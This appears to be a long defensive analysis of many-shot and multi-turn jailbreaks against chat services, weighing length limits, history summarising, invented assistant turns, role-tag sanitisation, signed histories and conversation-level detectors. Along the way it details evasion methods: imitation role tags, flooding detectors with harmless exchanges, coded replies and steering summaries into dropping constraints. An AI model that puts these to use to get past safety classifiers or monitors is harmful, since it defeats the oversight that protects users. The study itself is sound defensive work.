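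If length matters more than the number of examples in general, a service should limit tokens and need not worry much about how many examples they contain. Even if the number of examples matters more, a token limit is easier to enforce, because software can count tokens exactly but can only estimate where an invented example starts and ends. A rule that counted distinct examples would also have missed two kinds of filler that worked in Kim and colleagues' tests: ordinary prose with no examples, and one exchange repeated hundreds of times.

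Their results also suggest that no practical limit could prevent every failure. A service could avoid the late rise in attack success by capping length well below the maximum, but it can hardly refuse a 500-token message, and the early peak began at that length. With prose as filler, the early peak came at roughly 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Since these peaks appeared when a malicious role-play instruction preceded the filler, the remedy is to make the model or a filter reject that instruction.

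How the finding applies to newer models is also unclear. All the models in the main experiments had windows of about 128,000 tokens, so the late rise could depend on the prompt's absolute length or on how close it is to the model's maximum. A model with a million-token window would call for a limit below 100,000 tokens under the first explanation, but might allow several hundred thousand under the second. A developer can find out which applies by testing its own model with harmless filler at a range of lengths.

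### What users lose, and what a fresh start can give them

Microsoft's 1% figure may understate how much a strict limit would inconvenience people. It describes the first days of a search chatbot in 2023, when users mostly had questions to answer rather than long projects to finish. Even then, Microsoft mentioned a few two-hour sessions. A share of conversations can also hide the size of the loss, since it counts an afternoon-long chat the same as a request for a football score. Message counts don't measure token use either, and one pasted contract can exceed an 8,000-token limit in the first turn.

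The drawback of a length limit is much clearer for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) notes that agents can now work on a single task for several hours, and its experiments let the history grow to between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens before summarising it. An 8,000-token limit is at most a twentieth of that. It could suit a chatbot that answers questions about parcel deliveries, but it would make a coding agent useless. It would also rule out most prompts that use hundreds of labelled examples to teach a model a specialised task. A provider that serves all these customers would do better to set a limit for each application than a single limit for the model.

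Ending a conversation can sometimes improve the answers in ordinary chats. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split tasks that a user could state in one message into smaller pieces of information. For example, an arithmetic problem about a boy making snowballs became an opening question followed by separate messages about how many he needs, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 39% lower than when the model received the full instruction at the start.

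The wording of the pieces explained little of this loss. When Laban and Hayashi listed the same pieces in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance. Over several turns, the models mainly became less consistent. Performance in the best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full answer too early and then rely on that answer even after new information showed it was wrong.

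They also tested whether a reminder would help. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then a final message restating everything | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| All pieces in one message, with no earlier conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |

The final restatement recovered only part of the loss. Given the same information without the earlier conversation, GPT-4o scored 14 points higher and GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points higher. This is good evidence that old messages can hurt performance even after the user has restated everything clearly. A user who is stuck may do better to start a new chat with all the requirements in one message, and a service that ends chats could draft that message.

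But the experiment doesn't show that short chats are better in general. The simulated conversations lasted only a few turns, and each task could be restated in full in a single message. A novelist on the 200th exchange cannot easily do that with the plot, characters and style, because the earlier text is part of the work. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may recover from early mistakes more often.

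### What happens to safety when a service forgets

Long conversations can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI acknowledged this on 26 August 2025, in *Helping people when they need it most*, after several people had used ChatGPT during acute mental health crises. It said its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly recommend a suicide hotline at first but, after many more messages, give an answer that violated its safeguards.

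OpenAI chose to improve the model's behaviour in long chats rather than impose a strict length limit. ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions but doesn't force the user to stop. In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that an update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. It also claimed more than 95% reliability in longer, harder conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported further gains of 50% in long conversations involving suicide and self-harm and 16% in those involving harm to others.

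These are OpenAI's own results on tests it designed, and the tests cover people in distress or people who may hurt someone, so the results don't show how ChatGPT would handle 256 invented exchanges. They do show a problem with deleting old messages. If a user threatens a neighbour early in a conversation and later asks an ordinary question about door locks, the question will look harmless to the model once the service has deleted the threat.

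OpenAI's solution is to have a model trained for the purpose write separate, short "safety summaries" of facts that may matter to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT can use these summaries in later conversations for a limited time. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without them. OpenAI has applied the method only to self-harm and harm to others so far, but in principle a similar summary could record that an account had just sent 200 examples of harmful compliance, so that starting a new chat would not clear the attacker's record.

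### Deleting or summarising the history

When an attacker spreads examples over many turns, deleting the oldest messages works much like a token limit, because only the most recent examples reach the model. But a standard many-shot attack is entirely in the user's latest message, which the service has to keep, so the service also needs to limit the size of a single message. How well deleting old messages works against gradual escalation depends on how much of the early conversation the attacker still needs by the end. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* offers a way to measure this by removing earlier messages from the history, leaving the attacker's other messages unchanged, and checking whether the attack still succeeds.

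Most popular agents summarise the history instead. They do this when it reaches a set fraction of the context window, according to *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the software sends the entire history to a model with a fixed request for a summary, then replaces the history with that summary.

Agents summarise earlier context to save space, but they usually do it too late for it to be a strong defence. A 70,000-token attack fills only 7% of a million-token window, so it would not normally trigger a summary. Some designs, including the one in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), also keep the latest interaction word for word, which would preserve an attack sent as one message.

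A developer could summarise earlier with little apparent loss of performance. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, two models with million-token windows performed about equally well whether summarising began at 160,000 tokens, at 380,000 or in between. However, even the lowest threshold leaves room for about 590 medium examples, more than twice as many as Anil and colleagues used. The experiments measured how well agents completed their tasks, so they don't show how much earlier a service could summarise a novel or a personal conversation without annoying the user.

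Nobody seems to have published a test of how summarising harmful examples affects the attack. It would probably weaken the attack, because the model would see a few sentences about 200 exchanges instead of 200 answers to imitate. But *Prune the Summary, Not the History* points out that all later steps treat what a summary says as established, whether or not it is true. If the summary says that the assistant has been giving instructions for making explosives, the model might take this as a precedent and continue. The attack could also influence the summary itself, because the model that writes it must read every example. To test the effect of summarising, a developer could fill the history with examples up to the threshold and measure the NLL of a harmful answer just before and just after the summary replaces them.

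Summarising can also silently delete an agent's safety constraints during long sessions, according to *Governance Decay* (2026), which describes an attack that steers the summary into omitting a legitimate constraint. Keeping the full history does not solve the problem either, as the same paper cites work by Gamage (2026) in which prohibitions lost their effect as conversations grew longer. Developers can at least avoid the deletion by putting permanent rules in the fixed prompt at the start, which agents such as the one in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* keep separate from the summary.

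## Controlling who writes the assistant's earlier turns

A length limit treats a novelist's 200 exchanges with an assistant the same as an attacker's 200 invented ones, even though the model actually wrote the replies to the novelist. If a service could ensure that only the model's own words appeared under the assistant's role tag, it could accept long conversations and still reject the basic many-shot attack.

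How easily a service can control who writes the assistant's earlier turns depends on who stores the conversation. Consumer chat products usually keep the history on the company's server, where the user can't edit it. With an API, the developer's software usually stores the conversation and sends all of it to the model with every request.

A developer who builds a chatbot on an API can prevent users from editing the assistant's earlier replies by storing the conversation on the developer's own server and adding each reply as it arrives from the model. If the app instead keeps the conversation on the user's device and sends it back each time, the user can change those replies. But only the provider can stop an attacker with their own API key from inventing a history.

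### What providers let developers write

Anthropic lets developers write the assistant's earlier turns. Its API keeps no record of a conversation between requests by default, so developers have to send the earlier replies themselves. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says these replies "don't have to come from Claude". Anthropic's *Create a Message* limits a request to 100,000 messages, but a 256-shot attack needs only 513. In a million-token window, the limit would take effect only if the messages averaged fewer than ten tokens each.

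Anthropic has withdrawn a narrower option called prefill, in which the developer ended the conversation with an unfinished assistant message and the model continued it. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefill for enforcing a format, skipping introductions and keeping a role-play character consistent. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says developers also used it to get around unnecessary refusals. An attacker could try the same with a harmful request, by writing the first words of the answer.

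From Claude 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview onwards, the API returns an error if a request ends with a prefill. Anthropic says newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefill unnecessary, and its explanation does not mention jailbreaks. The one exception is that developers who retry a refused request on a substitute model can include the text the first model produced before it refused. Anthropic rejects the retry if that text doesn't match the original output.

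Developers can no longer write an assistant message at the end of the conversation, which makes it harder to combine a many-shot attack with a forced opening phrase. They can still write assistant messages earlier in the conversation, so the change has little effect on the many-shot attack itself.

A provider that stores the conversation history on its own server may still let developers write to it. OpenAI's *Messages* describes a deprecated interface that kept conversations in threads on the server but let developers set the content and role of each message they added. Rules can also differ between models from the same provider, so anyone assessing an OpenAI or Google API should test the exact model they plan to use. They could send a harmless conversation with an invented assistant reply that gives the name of the user's cat, then ask the model what it called the cat. If the model answers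 with the invented name, the interface accepts invented replies. A second request that ends halfway through an assistant's sentence would test for prefill.

### Removing role tags from user text

Even if a provider accepted only genuine assistant messages, an attacker could write a whole dialogue inside one user message. The most direct way is to type the model's real role tags, to make part of the message look like an assistant reply. Input sanitisation removes these tags before the text reaches the model. This is easy when the tags are reserved special tokens, as in Llama 3.1. If a model's tags were plain words such as "Assistant:", removing them could damage interview transcripts and plays.

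Attackers can respond by inventing their own tags. Ackerman and Panickssery simulated this on Llama 3.1 8B by replacing the real tags with random but plausible ones, kept the same throughout each attack. The table shows the percentage of answers that the two judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, rated appropriate before any training against the attack. A range means the judges gave different figures.

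| Requests | Shots | Real tags | Imitation tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | 48 | 54–56 | 99 |
| Harmful questions, second set | 48 | 71 | 100 |
| Harmful questions, third set | 28 | 78–79 | 100 |
| Insults | 4 | 58 | 49–60 |
| Insults | 48 | 3–4 | 27–46 |

Sanitisation stopped almost every attack that used harmful questions, but in the insults test, more than half of the answers were still inappropriate at 48 shots. Insults may be easier to elicit because the questions are harmless and the model only has to copy a tone that is obvious however the attacker marks the speakers. Adding examples still helped the attacker. With imitation tags, the share of appropriate answers fell from 49–60% at 4 shots to 27–46% at 48.

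The NLL measurements show the same difference between insults and harmful questions. The slope is the change in the logarithm of the NLL per token each time the number of shots doubles. Imitation tags left the slope unchanged on insults, at −0.013, but made it significantly flatter on all three sets of harmful questions.

The 99% result on the first set of harmful questions may also depend on the length of the attacks tested. With real tags, the logarithm of the NLL had fallen to −0.11 at 48 shots, when almost half the answers were harmful. With imitation tags it had reached −0.06 and was still falling by 0.022 with each doubling of the number of shots. At that rate it would reach −0.11 at roughly 150 to 230 shots, or about 19,000 to 29,000 tokens, which is more than the 8,192-token window allowed. This extrapolation is rough, and the same NLL might not produce the same share of harmful answers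 with both kinds of tag, but it suggests that a longer attack could get past sanitisation on harmful questions too.

### Why larger models may gain less from sanitisation

Anil and colleagues swapped the tags in their insults test, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes barely affected the slope, and the attack even seemed to become more effective. They suggest the model's safety training may have used only the standard format.

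The model represents each piece of text internally as a set of numbers. As the examples accumulated, the numbers for the unfamiliar tags came to resemble those for the real user and assistant tags. The model seems to learn from the prompt which tag marks which speaker, just as it learns any other pattern from examples. Removing the real tags therefore doesn't remove the roles if the attacker has enough room in the prompt to teach the model new tags.

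In both studies, changing the tags left the slope about the same on insults, but the results differ on whether unfamiliar tags help or hinder the attacker at a given number of shots. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama 3.1 8B resisted partly because it was too small to work out what the new tags meant. Some of their tags, such as a lone letter in angle brackets, were also harder to interpret than "Question" and "Answer".

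If they are right, sanitisation will probably protect larger models less. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from examples, so they might need only a few exchanges to recognise the new tags. Ackerman and Panickssery did not test a larger model, so the 99% result is weak evidence about one. A developer should repeat the test with readable labels and much longer prompts before relying on sanitisation. It is still worth using because it has little effect on ordinary users and rules out the most direct imitation of the model's own replies.

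A model might resist imitation better if every token were marked with who wrote it, since tags mark only where each message starts and ends. Ackerman and Panickssery tried this by adding one pattern of numbers to the model's internal state for the user's text and another for the assistant's. Without further training, the patterns were either too weak to stop the attack or so strong that they disrupted the model's normal use of its context.

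They then trained the model to use the patterns. It learned to pick out the assistant's tokens perfectly from a random mixture, but this did not help it refuse many-shot attacks. A model may correctly identify who wrote a passage and still treat it as an example to follow.

### What a ban would cost developers

A provider could reject every assistant message that a developer sends, but this would break ordinary chat software, because the developer has to send back the model's own replies when the API keeps no history. The provider could avoid this by storing every conversation itself, but some developers would still need to supply text that the model did not write in that conversation.

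Writing or editing the assistant's earlier turns isn't suspicious in itself. A user who moves from another company's chatbot may want to import a long conversation, and a developer may want to show the model a few sample exchanges before the real user arrives. Others correct an error in an earlier reply so that the model doesn't repeat it, or replace old turns with a summary.

The withdrawal of prefill caused problems for software that had been sending conversations ending with an assistant message without meaning to use prefill. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for a framework used to build agents, reports that this had caused silent failures or malformed requests with the newer Claude models. Agno fixed the problem by automatically adding a user message at the end.

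Developers could often work around a ban by moving the text into a user message. To resume an interrupted reply, Anthropic already recommends quoting the end of the reply in a user message and asking the model to continue. It also recommends putting sample answers inside labelled example tags. But an attacker could put 256 harmful answers in a user message the same way. A ban would therefore inconvenience developers and hinder attackers about as much as sanitisation does.

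### Server-held and signed histories

A less disruptive approach is for the provider to let developers keep the history but check that nobody has changed it. The provider could sign each reply with a code computed from the reply and everything before it, using a secret key. When the developer sent the conversation back, the provider would recompute the codes and detect any reply the developer had altered or invented.

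Anthropic already checks histories in a similar way, for a different purpose. Its API returns the model's reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", which the developer sends back with the next request. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now verifies that the system prompt, tools and messages before the block have not changed since the model produced it. The check applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026.

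The check is meant to prevent distillation, in which someone uses one model's output to train another without permission. A user could edit the conversation before a thinking block to get Claude to reveal the encrypted reasoning. The check is unlikely to stop a many-shot attack, because an invented history doesn't need to contain thinking blocks, and without them the API has nothing to compare. Developers can also choose to have mismatched blocks removed, and the request then goes through.

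This system does show the drawbacks of a wider check. Anthropic warns that developers may have to change software that summarises old turns, inserts reminders or changes the available tools during a conversation. Removing the blocks avoids the error but can greatly increase the number of tokens the model produces. Anthropic began with new accounts, where it saw the most abuse, and offers its own summarising feature for developers who had been rewriting the history themselves.

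Anthropic can also hold the whole conversation on its server. It introduced this option, called message threads, as a beta feature on 2 November 2026 to make requests smaller and faster. But a thread expires five minutes after its last request, so it can't restore a session a user saved the day before. The option is also voluntary, so an attacker can still send an invented history in the usual way.

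Even a mandatory check would miss several attacks. It would accept a gradual-escalation attack, because all of the assistant's replies are genuine. It would also accept a user message that contains an invented transcript, because the user did send that message. An attacker might also build a genuine history of harmful answers by requesting each reply many times and keeping the rare ones that comply. The provider could prevent this by allowing only one reply to each message, but users could then no longer ask for another version.

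A provider could instead allow the full context window when it can verify the assistant's replies, and set a lower token limit or apply closer screening when it can't. The novelist could then continue a 200-exchange conversation without interruption, and a developer with a few sample answers would notice no difference. The restrictions would mainly affect people who import long conversations from elsewhere. The provider would still have to apply the lower limit to long user messages, because the attacker could otherwise paste the invented dialogue there. This would also limit people who paste in hundreds of labelled examples.

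## Screening the whole conversation

Even if a provider verified every assistant reply, a user could still paste an invented dialogue into a message or escalate a genuine conversation step by step. To catch these attacks, a service has to examine the text itself. It can label text as safe or unsafe with a safety classifier, which is either a separate model or a small component that reads the main model's internal states. The harmful content in a many-shot prompt is usually obvious from the first example, but detection is still difficult because many classifiers read only part of a long conversation, and almost all the long conversations they process are harmless.

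### How much text to classify

Classifying only the latest message takes the least computation. This can catch a many-shot attack sent as one message, provided the classifier reads all of it, but it misses examples placed in earlier turns. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software that sends each request to a suitable model and can also screen it for jailbreaks. One setting makes its classifier read the full history instead of only the latest message, which catches more multi-turn attacks but takes longer.

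Another method in the same software compares each user message with stored examples of jailbreaks and harmless requests. A message's score is its similarity to the closest jailbreak minus its similarity to the closest harmless request, and the conversation gets the highest score of any message in it. One suspicious message is therefore enough to flag the conversation, however many harmless ones surround it.

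With overlapping windows, the classifier applies the same rule to groups of messages. It might score messages 1 to 3, then 2 to 4, and so on, and keep the highest score. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) compared windows of different sizes in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, using an existing detector called GradSafe. GradSafe adds the word "Sure" after a prompt, as if the model had begun to comply, and calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. Harmful prompts tend to push certain weights in a similar direction, so GradSafe measures how closely a new prompt's direction matches the average for known harmful prompts.

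They tested the detector on 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people and 2,000 conversations with similar numbers of turns from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless chat. Guessing gives 0.5.

| User messages scored together | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
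|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.561 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.564 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.573 |
| 7 | 0.736 | 0.555 |
| All | 0.738 | 0.591 |

On Llama, scoring each message separately worked best. In conversations with seven or more user messages, windows of one and two messages performed about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.74 for the whole history. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which harmless messages push the weights in unrelated directions and hide the effect of the harmful one. On Qwen, the whole history worked best, although no setting was much better than guessing. A developer therefore has to find the best window size for each model.

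Other classifiers also gained nothing from the full history. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave four models either the whole conversation or only the last five turns. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Meta's moderation model Llama Guard 4 scored 0.42 with the whole conversation and 0.51 with five turns. Two other models did better with five turns, and Qwen3Guard scored 0.51 both ways.

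Dilution should matter less in a plain many-shot attack, because nearly every example is harmful. The repetition helps the defender when the service keeps the highest score. If a classifier recognised each harmful example only 5% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would miss all 256 examples in about two attacks per million. But an attacker would probably disguise every example the same way, so the mistakes would not be independent. The classifier also has nothing to detect if the filler is harmless, as it was in some of Kim and colleagues' attacks.

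For many-shot attacks, windows should have a fixed number of tokens, because an invented dialogue inside one user message would otherwise form a single window. With windows of 2,000 tokens that each overlap the previous one by half, a 70,000-token prompt needs 69 classifications. A standard language model compares every token with every other, so the 69 windows involve 276 million comparisons, compared with 4.9 billion for one pass over the whole prompt. But the rest of the computation roughly doubles, since the classifier reads most tokens twice.

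### Detectors that connect one turn with another

A detector that screens a window of messages can only connect messages within that window. An attacker can split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and space them too far apart to fit in one window, so several teams have built detectors that carry information forward through the conversation.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage detector from the security company Zscaler. A small language model first reads each message separately and turns it into a numerical summary. A second network then compares the summaries with each other, looks back at individual words where needed, and estimates the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak. This lets the detector connect a question with a refusal several messages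 earlier without comparing every word in the conversation with every other.

The team trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, about half of them attacks, and tested it on another 14,038. The table compares the detector with general-purpose models asked to do the same job.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless chats flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical detector | 92.1% | 2.8% | 0.939 |
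| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% | 0.869 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% | 0.768 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four messages only | 36.2% | 3.4% | 0.514 |

This comparison favours the hierarchical detector, because its training covered most of the attack strategies in the benchmark. Hu and colleagues provide better evidence for the design by replacing the second network with a simple average of the message summaries. With the same first stage, this version caught only 75.6% of attacks and flagged 4.6% of harmless chats, so the relations between messages carry information that averaging loses.

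DeepContext, from the security company Highflame, keeps a running state instead of rereading old messages. The state is a list of 2,048 numbers, which a recurrent neural network updates after each user message:

new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × proposed state

The network computes z, a value between 0 and 1, separately for each number in the state, so it can keep one piece of information while replacing another. The final classifier receives both the state and the latest message, so it can still recognise a blatantly harmful request in the first turn. In a test with 210 attacks and 800 harmless chats, DeepContext caught 83% of the attacks, and 86% of its flags were correct. Its F1 was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the best of nine other systems.

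DeepContext is also fast, taking 19 milliseconds per turn. How much faster it is than IBM's Granite Guardian is less certain, because Albrethsen and colleagues list Granite Guardian at 125 milliseconds in their results but 1,430 milliseconds in their discussion.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) sets out a framework called Conversational Risk Accumulation, in which the detector tracks how far the conversation has moved from the user's opening purpose, how much sensitive information the replies have revealed about particular people or organisations, and whether the model's refusals have become less frequent over the last six turns.

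A weighted sum of these measures barely worked. On a benchmark of eight-turn conversations, its AUROC was 0.598, and it flagged two-thirds of the harmless chats at the threshold meant to catch 90% of attacks. Mishra and colleagues then trained CRA-Net, a small recurrent network, on the same measures plus details such as the length of each reply. Its AUROC was 0.993. After GPT-4o-mini reworded the templates behind the conversations, they retrained and retested the network, and its AUROC fell to 0.829. They concluded that part of the original score came from memorised wording. Another version, also trained to ignore the type of attack, scored 0.919 on both benchmarks.

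### When length gives the answer away

A detector can also score well by relying on the length of a conversation. In one version of CoSafe, a dataset of multi-turn attacks, every gradual attack has three user turns, while the direct attacks they are compared with have one. Mishra and colleagues point out that a program that only counted turns would separate the two perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. A detector that had learned this rule would do very well on the test but would also flag long, harmless conversations, such as those of novelists, programmers and data labellers.

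Length may also have helped DeepContext. The attacks in its test had a median of 7 turns and a maximum of 49, while the harmless chats had a median of 4 and a maximum of 18. Reporting the AUROC of turn count alone and of token count alone, next to the detector's own, would be a useful check.

Mishra and colleagues combined 750 of CoSafe's gradual attacks with 222 real chats from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had shared. All had three user turns, so the number of turns could not distinguish the attacks from the real chats.

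| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.695 |
| CRA-Net | 0.919 |
| CRA-Net, trained to ignore the type of attack | 0.929 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 0.997 |

Llama Guard had scored 0.996 on the reworded synthetic benchmark, so its success there was a poor guide to how well it would detect attacks written by people. Qwen3Guard, a small open model that reads the whole transcript, did well on both and beat the purpose-built detector. But three turns are too few to dilute an attack much, and a larger Qwen3Guard caught only 36% of the attacks in Albrethsen and colleagues' test.

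There are also reasons to doubt the figures. Mishra and colleagues report that at the threshold that caught 90% of attacks, Qwen3Guard flagged every harmless chat. This is incompatible with an AUROC of 0.997, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The weighted sum that barely worked on synthetic chats had an AUROC of 0.063 here, meaning it ranked the harmless chats above the attacks almost every time. Such a consistent reversal suggests that the two groups differ in some superficial way, such as topic or style, which other detectors might have used to rank the attacks higher.

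A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a threshold chosen on one dataset will work on another. When Mishra and colleagues kept the threshold they had chosen on synthetic conversations, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the human attacks and flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats. It ranked most attacks above most harmless chats, but the threshold was too high for the new data.

A fair test of a detector for many-shot attacks would need harmless conversations with hundreds of exchanges and as many tokens as the attacks. Some should contain alarming material for good reasons, such as a prompt that uses 300 hateful comments to teach a model to moderate such comments. Otherwise the detector could succeed just by measuring length or spotting offensive words.

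### What a flood of text can hide

The main model reads the whole many-shot prompt, so an attacker benefits if the detector reads less. The table shows what each detector reads and how long its test conversations were.

| Detector | What it reads | Length of test conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GradSafe with windows | User messages only | From 2 to 7 or more user messages |
| Hierarchical detector | The last 24 messages, up to 256 tokens of each | 2 to 102 messages |
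| DeepContext | Each user message, plus its running state | Up to 49 turns |
| CRA-Net | Numerical measures of each turn | 3 or 8 user turns |

None of these four studies tested a detector on hundreds of shots. Even 102 messages are only 51 exchanges. Hu and colleagues mention many-shot jailbreaking as one of the attacks that motivated their design, but their benchmark has no category for it and consists mainly of escalation, persuasion, role-play and similar strategies.

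The hierarchical detector might still catch a plain attack with 256 invented exchanges, because the last 24 messages would include eleven complete harmful exchanges. But if the attacker added twelve harmless exchanges after the examples, the detector would process none of the harmful ones. These exchanges might weaken the attack a little, but they would make up less than 5% of the examples. If the attacker instead put the whole dialogue in one user message, the detector would process at most 256 tokens of it, which is less than one example of average length.

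Hu and colleagues' tests provide little evidence about this weakness. The conversations averaged 9.3 messages and about 1,960 tokens, or roughly 210 tokens per message, so neither limit would have removed much text from a typical conversation.

DeepContext has no fixed limit on the number of turns, but its memory can fade. If the network replaced 10% of its state at each turn, about 12% of the old state would remain after 20 harmless turns and 0.5% after 50. Training can teach the network to keep important information for longer, but the tests had at most 49 turns, so they don't show whether that information would last through hundreds. DeepContext encodes only the user's side of the conversation, so it would process the invented questions but not the harmful answers placed under the assistant's tag.

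The Conversational Risk Accumulation measures have a different problem, because they track change over a conversation. In a many-shot prompt, the invented assistant complies in every example, so refusals never become less frequent. The harmful purpose is also present from the start, so there is little drift to measure.

CRA-Net did much worse on two types of attack when Mishra and colleagues left the type being tested out of its training data. For attacks that hide a harmful request among long, harmless messages, its AUROC fell from 0.974 to 0.636. For attacks that split a task into harmless-looking parts, it fell from 0.905 to 0.339. None of the detectors in the table seems to have been trained on many-shot attacks, so these results are probably a better guide to their performance on such attacks than the headline scores.

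Before using any of these detectors, a developer can test whether flooding weakens it. The test would start with a plain attack at the longest input the service accepts, then add harmless exchanges between or after the examples, and finally put everything in one user message. If detection drops sharply, the service could classify overlapping windows across the full input or reject input that its classifier can't process. Another reason to prefer short windows is that a classifier that is a language model may learn from the examples in its input.

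### Checking the reply before the user sees it

An attacker can hide the examples from a detector, but the attack succeeds only if the model produces a harmful reply. A service can therefore hold each reply until a classifier has checked it. The classifier needs the user's question and perhaps some recent context, but it can recognise instructions for making a weapon without processing 256 examples.

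A detector that checks only the user's messages can miss Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually. Sheta and colleagues collected 149 successful Crescendo conversations with Llama 3.1 8B and tested GradSafe on them. Its AUROC was 0.502, about chance, when it scored user messages one at a time. With windows of three, the AUROC was 0.305, which means that the attacks usually scored as safer than ordinary chats. The users' questions were neutral and formal, and the harmful material typically appeared in the model's answers, which GradSafe was not given.

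In *SpecGuard*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that combines evidence from the user's messages and the model's replies. It uses text-matching rules to record 15 kinds of fact, such as whether the user has stated a harmful aim, asked the model to continue, or received detailed instructions. It then looks for ten forbidden patterns, four within a single exchange and six across two consecutive exchanges. In one pattern, the user states a harmful aim, then asks the model to continue, and the next reply gives substantial detail without refusing. The service holds each reply and releases it only if no pattern matches.

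A user's words alone can never trigger SpecGuard. If a novelist asks how a character might poison someone, the monitor allows the reply unless it contains practical details that the rules forbid. Once a pattern matches, the match stays on record, so later harmless text can't erase it. Because SpecGuard relies on text matching, unusual wording or a coded reply could avoid the rules.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also screen replies, and their successor judges each reply in the context of the conversation. Context matters because a reply that is harmless alone can complete a dangerous set of instructions. A sensible system would check each reply against the last few turns, where flooding has little effect, and separately check the full conversation for tasks split across many turns.

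The drawback is that users have to wait for the complete reply instead of watching the text appear. The service could check the reply in pieces and display each one as it passes, but the user might then see the start of a harmful answer before the classifier recognises it.

### False alarms in a million chats

Because attacks are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose that 100 of a service's million chats are attacks. A classifier that catches 92% of attacks and wrongly flags 3% of harmless chats will catch 92 attacks and raise about 30,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 330 will be correct.

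The next table repeats the calculation with published rates. DeepContext's false-alarm rate is an estimate from the share of its flags that were correct.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless chats flagged | Catches per 100 attacks | False alarms per million chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical detector | 92.1% | 2.8% | 92 | 28,000 |
| DeepContext | 83% | about 3.5% | 83 | 35,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% | 78 | 58,000 |
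| GradSafe, single messages | 50.8% | 10% | 51 | 100,000 |
| CRA-Net, human-written attacks | 20.7% | 1.8% | 21 | 18,000 |

Hu and colleagues report that 95.9% of the hierarchical detector's flags were correct, but 42% of the conversations in their benchmark were attacks. If there were 100 attacks in a million chats, only about 0.3% of the same detector's flags would be correct. For half its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless chat in 11,000. To confirm such a low rate with 95% confidence, a developer would need to test the detector on about 33,000 harmless chats without a false alarm, and the benchmark had only 8,182.

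The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless chats the developer uses. In one test, Sheta and colleagues replaced the real chats with 183 polite, mostly short conversations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. With three-message windows, GradSafe had an AUROC of 0.984 and wrongly flagged 8.7% of these conversations at the best threshold. At the same threshold, it flagged 90.9% of the real chats.

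A developer can instead set the threshold using real, harmless chats and accept the resulting detection rate. Mishra and colleagues did this with 1,000 ShareGPT chats. The version of CRA-Net trained to ignore the type of attack flagged all of them at its original threshold of 0.476. At 0.492, it flagged none of them and still caught every attack in the synthetic test.

This result is less reliable than it looks. A change of 0.016 was enough to switch from flagging everyone to flagging no one, so a small shift in the service's traffic could undo it. Mishra and colleagues also used the same 1,000 chats to choose the threshold and to measure the false alarms. Even zero false alarms in a fresh sample of that size would be compatible with a true rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 per million.

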